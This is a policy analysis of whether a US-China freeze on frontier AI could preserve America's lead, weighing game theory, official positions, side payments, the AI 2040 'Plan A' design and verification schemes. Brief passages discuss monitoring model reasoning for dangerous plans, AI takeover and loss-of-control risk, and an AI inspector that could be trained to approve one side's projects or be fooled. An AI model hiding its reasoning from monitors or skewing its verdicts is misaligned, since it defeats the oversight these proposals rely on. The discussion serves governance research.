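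A government that thinks rushing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that waiting would halve it, would need to be about 90% sure of keeping its lead before it chose to wait, even if it could tolerate a rival-led world. A government that sees no risk would wait only if it was certain to stay ahead. Carlsmith warns that such a government might rush whatever the other side did, and might not even want a deal under which everyone slowed down. He also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second racer adds its own risk of catastrophe to the first one's, so a country may do better to hold back even while its rival races.

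Expectations can decide the outcome in a stag hunt. When Bessent ruled out a pause because the Chinese wouldn't pause, he gave China a reason not to pause either. Carlsmith argues that such predictions can be self-fulfilling, and that a country makes cooperation more likely by credibly showing that it would do its part.

### What the follower would need

The same arithmetic shows why the follower may reject a freeze that the leader would accept. Suppose China's beliefs are the reverse of those in Carlsmith's example, so that it puts the risk at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if the United States does. If the United States has a chance p of leading after the freeze, China has a chance of 1 − p.

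A freeze that guaranteed the American lead would be ideal for the United States, whose payoff would be 0.9 from waiting and 0.5 from rushing. China would prefer waiting to rushing alone only if it considered an American-led world more than 5/9 as good as a Chinese-led one. If the freeze gave each side an even chance of leading afterwards, that threshold would fall to 1/9, and the same threshold would apply to the United States' view of a Chinese-led world. If each side saw no value in a world led by the other, no odds would satisfy both, since each would need a better than 56% chance of leading.

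China might still sign a freeze that it would be tempted to break. If it refused, it could not expect the United States to wait, so the alternative would be an open race that it would probably lose. If it had a one-in-five chance of winning that race, it would prefer even a freeze that guaranteed the American lead, as long as v was above about 0.17. With v between 0.17 and 0.56, China would have good reason to sign and then to cheat if it thought it could finish a secret project. This calculation exaggerates the temptation, because it assumes that a cheat always reaches superintelligence before anyone notices. Even so, inspections matter most for a country that signs mainly because the alternative is worse.

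### China's public position

China's government supports cooperation on AI safety but has not asked for a freeze. Its officials and state media mostly treat American calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article from September, quotes Chinese experts who see no real difference between the American companies that want to slow down and the officials who refuse, and who think both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, predicted that no company would slow down because they all "want others to slow down while they keep running".

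The Global Times is a state newspaper and chose which experts to quote, so the article is better evidence of the official mood than of what Chinese specialists think. But the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's plan for a slowdown comes with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. An American might think those measures make a slowdown safe, but a Chinese official could easily see them as a way to hold China back while the United States gets a head start.

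Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded more mildly to the talk of slowing down, saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Later that month, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported his view that the United Nations should be the main channel for that governance.

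China's president, Xi Jinping, talks more about access to AI than about limits on it. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices (The Daily Jagran, 2026). A hold-in-place freeze would make unequal access official policy. In November China hosted the annual summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen. In his speech to the other leaders, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community*, Xi (2026) called for an open ecosystem for innovation and "the broad application of AI", and said nothing about slowing down. A year earlier, in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, Xi (2025) had at least asked for AI to be safe as well as beneficial, and had promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to work on rules and technical standards.

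Some of China's most senior AI scientists favour restraint. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. So did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. They and their foreign co-authors argued that governments should be prepared to halt the development of AI with worrying capabilities. In 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

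These scientists are not dissidents. Xi, for example, praised Yao in a public letter in 2024. But the ban they signed sets the same limit for everyone, so their support for it is little evidence that they would accept a freeze that kept China behind.

### The American position

American leaders mostly treat losing to China as a greater danger than AI itself. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

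Trump rejected international limits at the APEC summit, saying the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the term his administration uses for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but admitted that it had some bad elements that needed careful management. On this view, the danger is too small to justify much risk to the lead, as in the bottom row of the table of risks above.

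The American position is not unanimous. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who placed the "AI war" advertisement in 2025 and is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He did not ask for a freeze, but he now takes loss of control seriously, despite being one of the race's best-known promoters.

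The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the defence department's policy chief, on what the United States wants from China in general. He is open to some kind of deal but insists on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific". Applied to AI, that condition would rule out a common ceiling that let China catch up. A hold-in-place freeze would fit it much better, but China has the most reason to refuse that version.

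Each side also tends to treat the other's interest in restraint as a warning sign, as Dodge and Hochberg do in Washington and the Global Times's experts do in China. A proposal from either government would therefore meet suspicion from the other, however fair it was.

### What the two governments are discussing

By early December 2026 the United States and China had a working dialogue about AI risks, but the subjects they had made public did not include a limit on capabilities.

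The current dialogue began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. But their motives for talking may differ. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in an earlier round of talks, China seemed to want to stabilise relations generally, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, focused on security and the technology itself.

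Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

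According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported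 that Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Some of this could help a later freeze. If both governments used the same tests, they would find it easier to agree on what level a model had reached, and an incident channel could give them the same evidence of danger. But they disagree on where to negotiate. China wants the United Nations to have the main role, while Trump rejects anything that resembles global regulation. So far, both have accepted only direct talks.

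### Why China might sign anyway

The most obvious reason for both to accept a freeze is that an AI nobody could control would threaten Beijing as much as Washington. Xi already says that AI must stay under human control. A serious accident might persuade both governments that the risks were closer to Carlsmith's 50% than to zero. Judging by the table of risks, this would matter a great deal, because a country that fears extinction can accept a much lower chance of leading.

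China might also sign because it feared that the US would pull much further ahead. Carlsmith argues that even a country that isn't convinced uncontrolled AI is dangerous could want restraint, to keep another country from seeking military supremacy and to avoid a war to stop it. If automated research was about to multiply the American lead, China might prefer a freeze that kept it seven months behind.

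Patell and Guest examine the same fear from the American side. They worry that China or another rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage, so they consider how the United States could show that it would never use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They call this policy "restraint", but it is a promise about how to use AI and does not limit capabilities.

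They identify two reasons why a rival might not believe the promise. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change when new leaders take office or power tempts the existing ones. Trump unintentionally illustrated this in Shenzhen when, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, and a freeze might last longer.

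A public promise helps only a little. Fearon argues that democratic leaders suffer for breaking their word, which assumes that voters care. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they could not do so if the United States had become dominant. Promises from AI companies would not be enough either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company's lab, as part of American state power.

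They therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. They also suggest other options, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI systems behave. They admit that reassurance is very hard if China is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but they think real governments would be less sure. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy China. If China has such doubts, reassurance only has to make war look like the worse choice.

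A freeze would help with the power shift problem, because the United States could not gain the new power that would make its old promises worthless. But it would also make China harder to reassure in one respect. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust the United States only for a while. Under a hold-in-place freeze, China could not catch up, so it would need to trust the United States for as long as the freeze lasted. It would also need to know what would happen when the freeze ended, because American companies would then start with more capable AI and more chips.

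### Could the United States pay China to stay behind?

A side payment is something of value that one party gives another to make an agreement acceptable. Peaceful nuclear technology was a side payment in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Grieco's formula, a payment raises the follower's gain and lowers the leader's, and both changes narrow the gap. In the earlier example with k at 2, a payment of 1 from the United States to China would leave the United States with a gain of 9 and China with a gain of 7, which would raise the deal's value to China from −2 to 3.

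China most obviously wants chips and relief from export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral" of new American controls. The latest restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. They require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt American companies, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

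But chips are a bad thing to offer China in exchange for a freeze that is supposed to preserve the lead. Even if the treaty stopped China from using them to train better models, China would still have them when the freeze ended. Older chips would erode the lead less, but Beijing might not value them much. Trump has suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. China can already buy the less advanced H200 with a licence, and Bessent says it has ordered few of them because it is trying to develop its own chips.

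Trade concessions would do less to help China catch up. The two governments have already set up a Board of Trade to agree tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in September that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks. The United States could also let Chinese hospitals and factories use American models without giving away the models themselves, although it would have to prevent distillation. Any such offer would probably be too small if Chinese leaders think AI will decide which country is more powerful.

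China also has leverage. It dominates rare earth processing, and it suspended until late November a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It could therefore ask for more in return for accepting a freeze, or threaten to cut off supplies if the United States refused to relax its controls.

The timing of a payment would matter as much as its size. China could accept a single large payment and start a secret project the next day. Annual payments that stopped if inspectors found a violation would give China something to lose by cheating, like the reward in Coe and Vaynman's model. But the United States would have to keep paying under several presidents, and China would have to believe that the payments would continue.

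## Can a freeze be designed to protect the lead?

No published design seems likely to keep the American lead, win China's agreement and leave room for safety research all at once. The designs that best protect the lead either require China to accept second place or do not depend on its agreement. The most detailed plan that China might accept would give it American methods and a much larger share of the world's chips. Any plan that lets development continue also needs someone to approve each new step, and the approval itself can reveal the leader's methods.

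### Widen the lead first

Amodei, quoted by Qian, wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" because a larger lead gives them more time to slow down. Anthropic's *2028* paper proposes ways to enlarge it. The United States would stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese companies and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress would clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and American companies would share intelligence about them. Anthropic thinks these steps might secure a lead of 12–24 months by 2028.

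A 24-month lead would be very useful because it would last four years if American companies worked at half speed and China did not slow down.

The lower end of Anthropic's range looks achievable on the Institute for Progress's figures, which imply a lead of about 13 months if distillation stopped completely. The upper end is much harder to reach. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds 3.25 months, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's compute, and Anthropic cites a study's estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds, because companies with more chips find better methods and increasingly use their own models to find them. But relying on this effect would mean speeding up automated research, the part of AI development that many supporters of a slowdown most want to delay.

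This design doesn't need China's consent. Anthropic argues that it would also make safety talks with China more productive. That is plausible if Chinese leaders conclude they would lose an open race, since they would then have less to give up by signing. But a later freeze would hold them much further behind than one signed today, and Beijing already regards the controls as containment.

Anthropic shares Aschenbrenner's view that companies in a close race will skip safety precautions. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A bigger lead would relieve the pressure on American companies, but it would not make them spend the extra time on safety.

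Anthropic would benefit commercially from its advice. Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken its cheaper Chinese competitors, and Anthropic also asks the government to promote exports of American AI. However, people with the opposite interest support the paper's claim that a lack of chips holds China back. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

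American policy has not consistently followed this approach. Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, called the decision "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to Quartz. Fudan University relays a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total, although Bessent says China has ordered few.

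A more basic problem is that nobody Qian met in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that the fear of China is largely psychological. When evaluators find that Chinese models are months behind, people who worry about China point to its other strengths. A larger lead on capability tests can't settle worries about those strengths, so the United States could double its lead and still not feel ready to slow down. "Get ahead first" would then become a permanent argument against any limit on the speed of AI development.

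Washington could make the condition more precise, for example by committing in advance to slow down once independent evaluators have found a 12-month lead in two successive assessments. Without such a commitment, widening the lead is a policy for winning the race, and the slowdown may never come.

### A coalition that enforces restraint

Amodei's 2024 "entente" proposal went further. A coalition of democracies would use its advantage in chips and AI to gain military superiority, and would offer benefits to countries that supported it. Carlsmith points out that, although Amodei's essay was not mainly about safety, such a coalition could also enforce limits on dangerous AI.

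Aschenbrenner proposed something similar that year. The United States would wait until it was clear that it would win, then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on its AI development in return for peaceful uses of superintelligence and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

This design protects the lead better than any other, because the coalition decides what everyone else may build. It also avoids much of the difficulty with approvals, since the coalition doesn't have to show its methods to China. Amodei hoped that non-democracies would eventually join willingly, but they would have no choice at first.

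If China's leaders believed that the coalition was about to gain permanent military superiority, they might attack chip factories or data centres while they still could. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a great-power war grows the more a plan relies on threats and on cyber or military attacks against forbidden projects. He also doubts a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage, because it would stop working once someone developed a good defence.

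The coalition would also have to race until it was strong enough to impose its rules, leaving less time for safety work during the period when AI becomes most dangerous. Afterwards, one country or alliance would control both the best AI and the power to stop everyone else's. Carlsmith counts this concentration of power among his main worries about capability restraint, even if the coalition is democratic. Sunset clauses and several independent oversight bodies might help, but a coalition with overwhelming military power could ignore them.

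### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The most detailed design for a negotiated freeze is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, gives the sequence:

1. The United States, China and other countries publicly declare their computing infrastructure.
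2. Everyone stops training new models, and inspectors check that the chips only run existing ones.
3. The governments negotiate joint rules.
4. Training resumes, but leading companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a scenario, Plan A, in which large-scale AI research stops for only about six months, in 2029. Plan A is therefore mostly a slowdown. After training resumes, a joint body called the Consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use, and capabilities rise mainly because companies add chips.

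*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why the plan's slowdown includes a huge expansion of computing power. Inspectors can count and guard chips, whereas a better algorithm can leak to a secret project. Extra chips also let companies accept a "safety tax", which means using a safer method that needs more compute for the same result. For example, today's models write out much of their reasoning in readable language, which helps people notice if a model is planning something dangerous. Models that reasoned in internal numbers might be more efficient but harder to monitor. Under the deal, governments could ban them and use more chips to make up for any lost efficiency.

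Both governments would know where all the AI chips were, so each could check that the other was complying. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls the aim a "trustless" deal, in which neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them.

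Plan A helps safety work more than the other designs do, but it does not preserve the American lead. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that in the scenario, the American share of world compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, this would cut the American advantage in chips from about 11 months to less than three. China would also have all the published American algorithms, though model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay secret.

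China therefore has good reasons to accept, and the United States has good reasons to refuse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Washington is least likely to make the concessions that Beijing most wants, and that Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. The AI Futures Project might reply that the lead is worth giving up. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one person's guesses at the chance of a great future: 95% if governments carry out Plan A well, 50% with a crude ten-year cap on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. Forethought agrees that Plan A reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance, but would prefer a version that stays closer to the present balance of power.

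### Unequal limits and tightening caps

That version might give each country its own limit. No prominent proposal appears to set permanent, separate ceilings for the United States and China. The closest is Plan A, which would have each country keep some chips in "cold storage", a reserve for use if the deal fails. The reserves would roughly match the balance before the deal, 80% to 8%.

Carlsmith suggests compute limits that tighten as algorithms improve, and in 2023 Miotti and Wasil had proposed revising a common cap in this way. Separate quotas for each country could be tightened the same way. In the earlier example, the two countries have 16 units and 1 unit of compute, and effective compute of 16 and 4. If methods became twice as good in a year, inspectors would cut the quotas to 8 and 0.5 to keep each country's effective compute the same. If methods improved sixfold, the quotas would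 have to fall to about 2.7 and 0.17.

The gap would hold only if inspectors knew how good each side's methods were. If the follower secretly became twice as efficient as inspectors believed, its effective compute would be 8 instead of 4, and the leader would lose half its advantage. Companies could still use chips outside the quota to serve customers or do safety research.

The obvious difficulty is getting China to accept. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage and got a freeze on Pacific bases in return. Here the ratio would be 16 to 1, and China would have to keep cutting its small quota.

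The AI Futures Project suggests a maximum level of risk for domestic pacing, which would be more flexible than a quota. The United States would tighten its rules if China introduced similar ones and relax them if China sped up. This protects the lead without asking China to agree to second place, but China could force the United States to accept more risk by speeding up.

### Why approval can cost the leader its methods

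A permanent freeze would need no approvals, but Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake because restraint is unlikely to last for decades and the world needs a safe way to resume development. He imagines a system in which a developer must meet certain standards before each new stage of development.

Within one country, the risk of leaking trade secrets is manageable. An American company would send a regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system is safe. The safety case would contain trade secrets, because the danger may depend on how the company trains the model and what behaviour it rewards, but the regulator's staff would face penalties for leaking them.

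Rivals have no regulator they both trust, and Washington would assume that anything Chinese staff saw had reached Beijing. If China also had a secret project, American methods would speed it up, which would shorten the time everyone could safely wait. The same would happen at the next approval.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by sharing its methods depends on how much better they are than China's. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, sharing them would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months if they were twice as efficient as China's, and by 6.5 months if they were four times as efficient. The actual loss may be small, because Chinese companies already copy so much. Carlsmith allows that sharing secrets may not change much if companies can't keep them anyway, but he still expects the leading country's security officials to resist.

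### Checking safety without revealing the methods

Plan A tries to estimate how much three forms of disclosure would leak. "Total research transparency" means publishing all training code and algorithms. Under "filtered transparency", selected auditors and researchers work in long-term isolation and send out reports that omit sensitive details. Under "algorithmic security", they are isolated in the same way but send out almost nothing except an occasional yes or no.

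| Form of disclosure | Total progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 0% |

The figures are the authors' guesses, based on the assumption that methods and data produce half of all progress and training compute produces the other half. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* labels one of the underlying columns as the share of methods "defended", but the totals add up only if it is the share that leaks. On that reading, total transparency leaks 67% of progress in methods and data and 10% of model weights, for an average of about 38%.

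Filtered transparency is the most developed proposal for using neutral evaluators. An international body might recruit citizens of countries with no leading AI company and isolate them while they work. But an evaluator who understands a new training method can remember it, and may later change jobs, take a bribe or receive a threat. RAND finds that algorithmic insights can be stolen in many ways, mainly through people. It treats compartmentalisation, letting each person see only part of the work, as a core protection. That conflicts with evaluation, because someone has to understand the whole system to judge whether it is safe.

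An AI system could inspect a project inside a sealed facility and reveal only whether the project had passed. This would protect the lead best, but both governments would have to trust the system. China would worry that the United States had trained it to approve American projects, and each side would want to examine the system without letting the other learn how to fool it. A government that objected to a verdict would also have no way to question a mistake, because it wouldn't see the reasons. The technology needs a lot more work. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American government and industry develop verification tools together, build hardware testbeds and construct one fully verifiable data centre.

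Governments also have to agree on the question that the yes or no answers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what others were doing, but not how they would settle a disagreement about what to ban. Automated checks work best for precise rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, but whether a new kind of AI will obey people is a judgement on which experts disagree.

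**Shared methods.** If everyone publishes their methods, evaluators have no secrets to leak. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Independent researchers could check one another's work, and each country could keep its own regulator because it could see what the others allowed. Companies would have less reason to look for more powerful methods, because competitors could copy them at once. They would also have less reason to pay for safety research, so Plan A would subsidise it. Sharing solves the approval problem by giving up the algorithmic lead, which would leave the United States dependent on its chips and model weights to stay ahead.

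A freeze could approve no large training runs at all. The MIRI treaty draft comes closest to this, since it bans them without setting a date or a test for allowing them again. Banning new research also leaves fewer new methods to leak. Researchers could still study existing models, but they could not learn how their safety techniques worked on more capable ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats this as a serious loss, because findings about one generation of AI may not apply to the next.

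For the United States, filtered transparency is probably the least bad compromise. It would let outsiders check some of the reasoning behind an approval and might still protect most American progress. China would get less information than under Plan A's preferred option, so it would probably want something else in return.

### Who restarts fastest?

The Plan A team estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within about ten years. The restart of AI development therefore matters almost as much as the freeze. Its outcome would depend on chips, people and what each side had prepared in secret.

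Under Plan A, the American position depends on whether the two governments destroy their newer data centres. If they do, they fall back on their reserves, and the United States has ten times China's compute again, though China would keep the published algorithms and probably better chip technology. If the governments don't destroy them, the American advantage is less than two to one.

Forethought doubts that they would go through with it. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own, and its compute would fall from about half the American level to a tenth. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild, so China would also wreck much of its own economy.

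The extra chips, which Forethought calls "dry tinder", would also make the new race much faster. In the scenario, world compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway loop of automated AI research about five times faster, so a loop that would have taken a year at the start could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If Washington hesitated for three days in 2033, it could lose as much progress as it would have lost in two and a half months before the deal, and a country that started a week late would benefit little from having more stored chips.

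Human researchers would matter less at that speed, because AI systems would do most of the research, but they would matter more after a shorter freeze. American companies have more of them. Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Under Plan A, those researchers would keep working and could resume capabilities work as soon as the freeze ended. Under a long research ban, American companies could lose much of that advantage as specialists moved to other work.

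Secret preparation favours whoever cheats, as the Soviet Union showed when it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. The Plan A team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute, and the team thinks an American project could divert about as much. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team gives it a 10% chance of secretly developing, before 2040, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. One author's estimate is about 20%, but it also counts projects that are discovered and still force the others to respond. A cheat could also use any published algorithm that the Consortium had banned.

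Forethought would start with the opposite design, in which governments stop building AI chips and chip factories but let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. This would leave much less computing power available to fuel a sudden jump in capabilities, and the United States would keep most of its advantage in chips for a restart. Governments could still add chips later if they needed them for safety, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that progress would depend on methods, which are much easier to steal than chips. Forethought suggests improving security and using methods that work only on very large clusters or specialised chips, so that a small secret project would gain little from stealing them.
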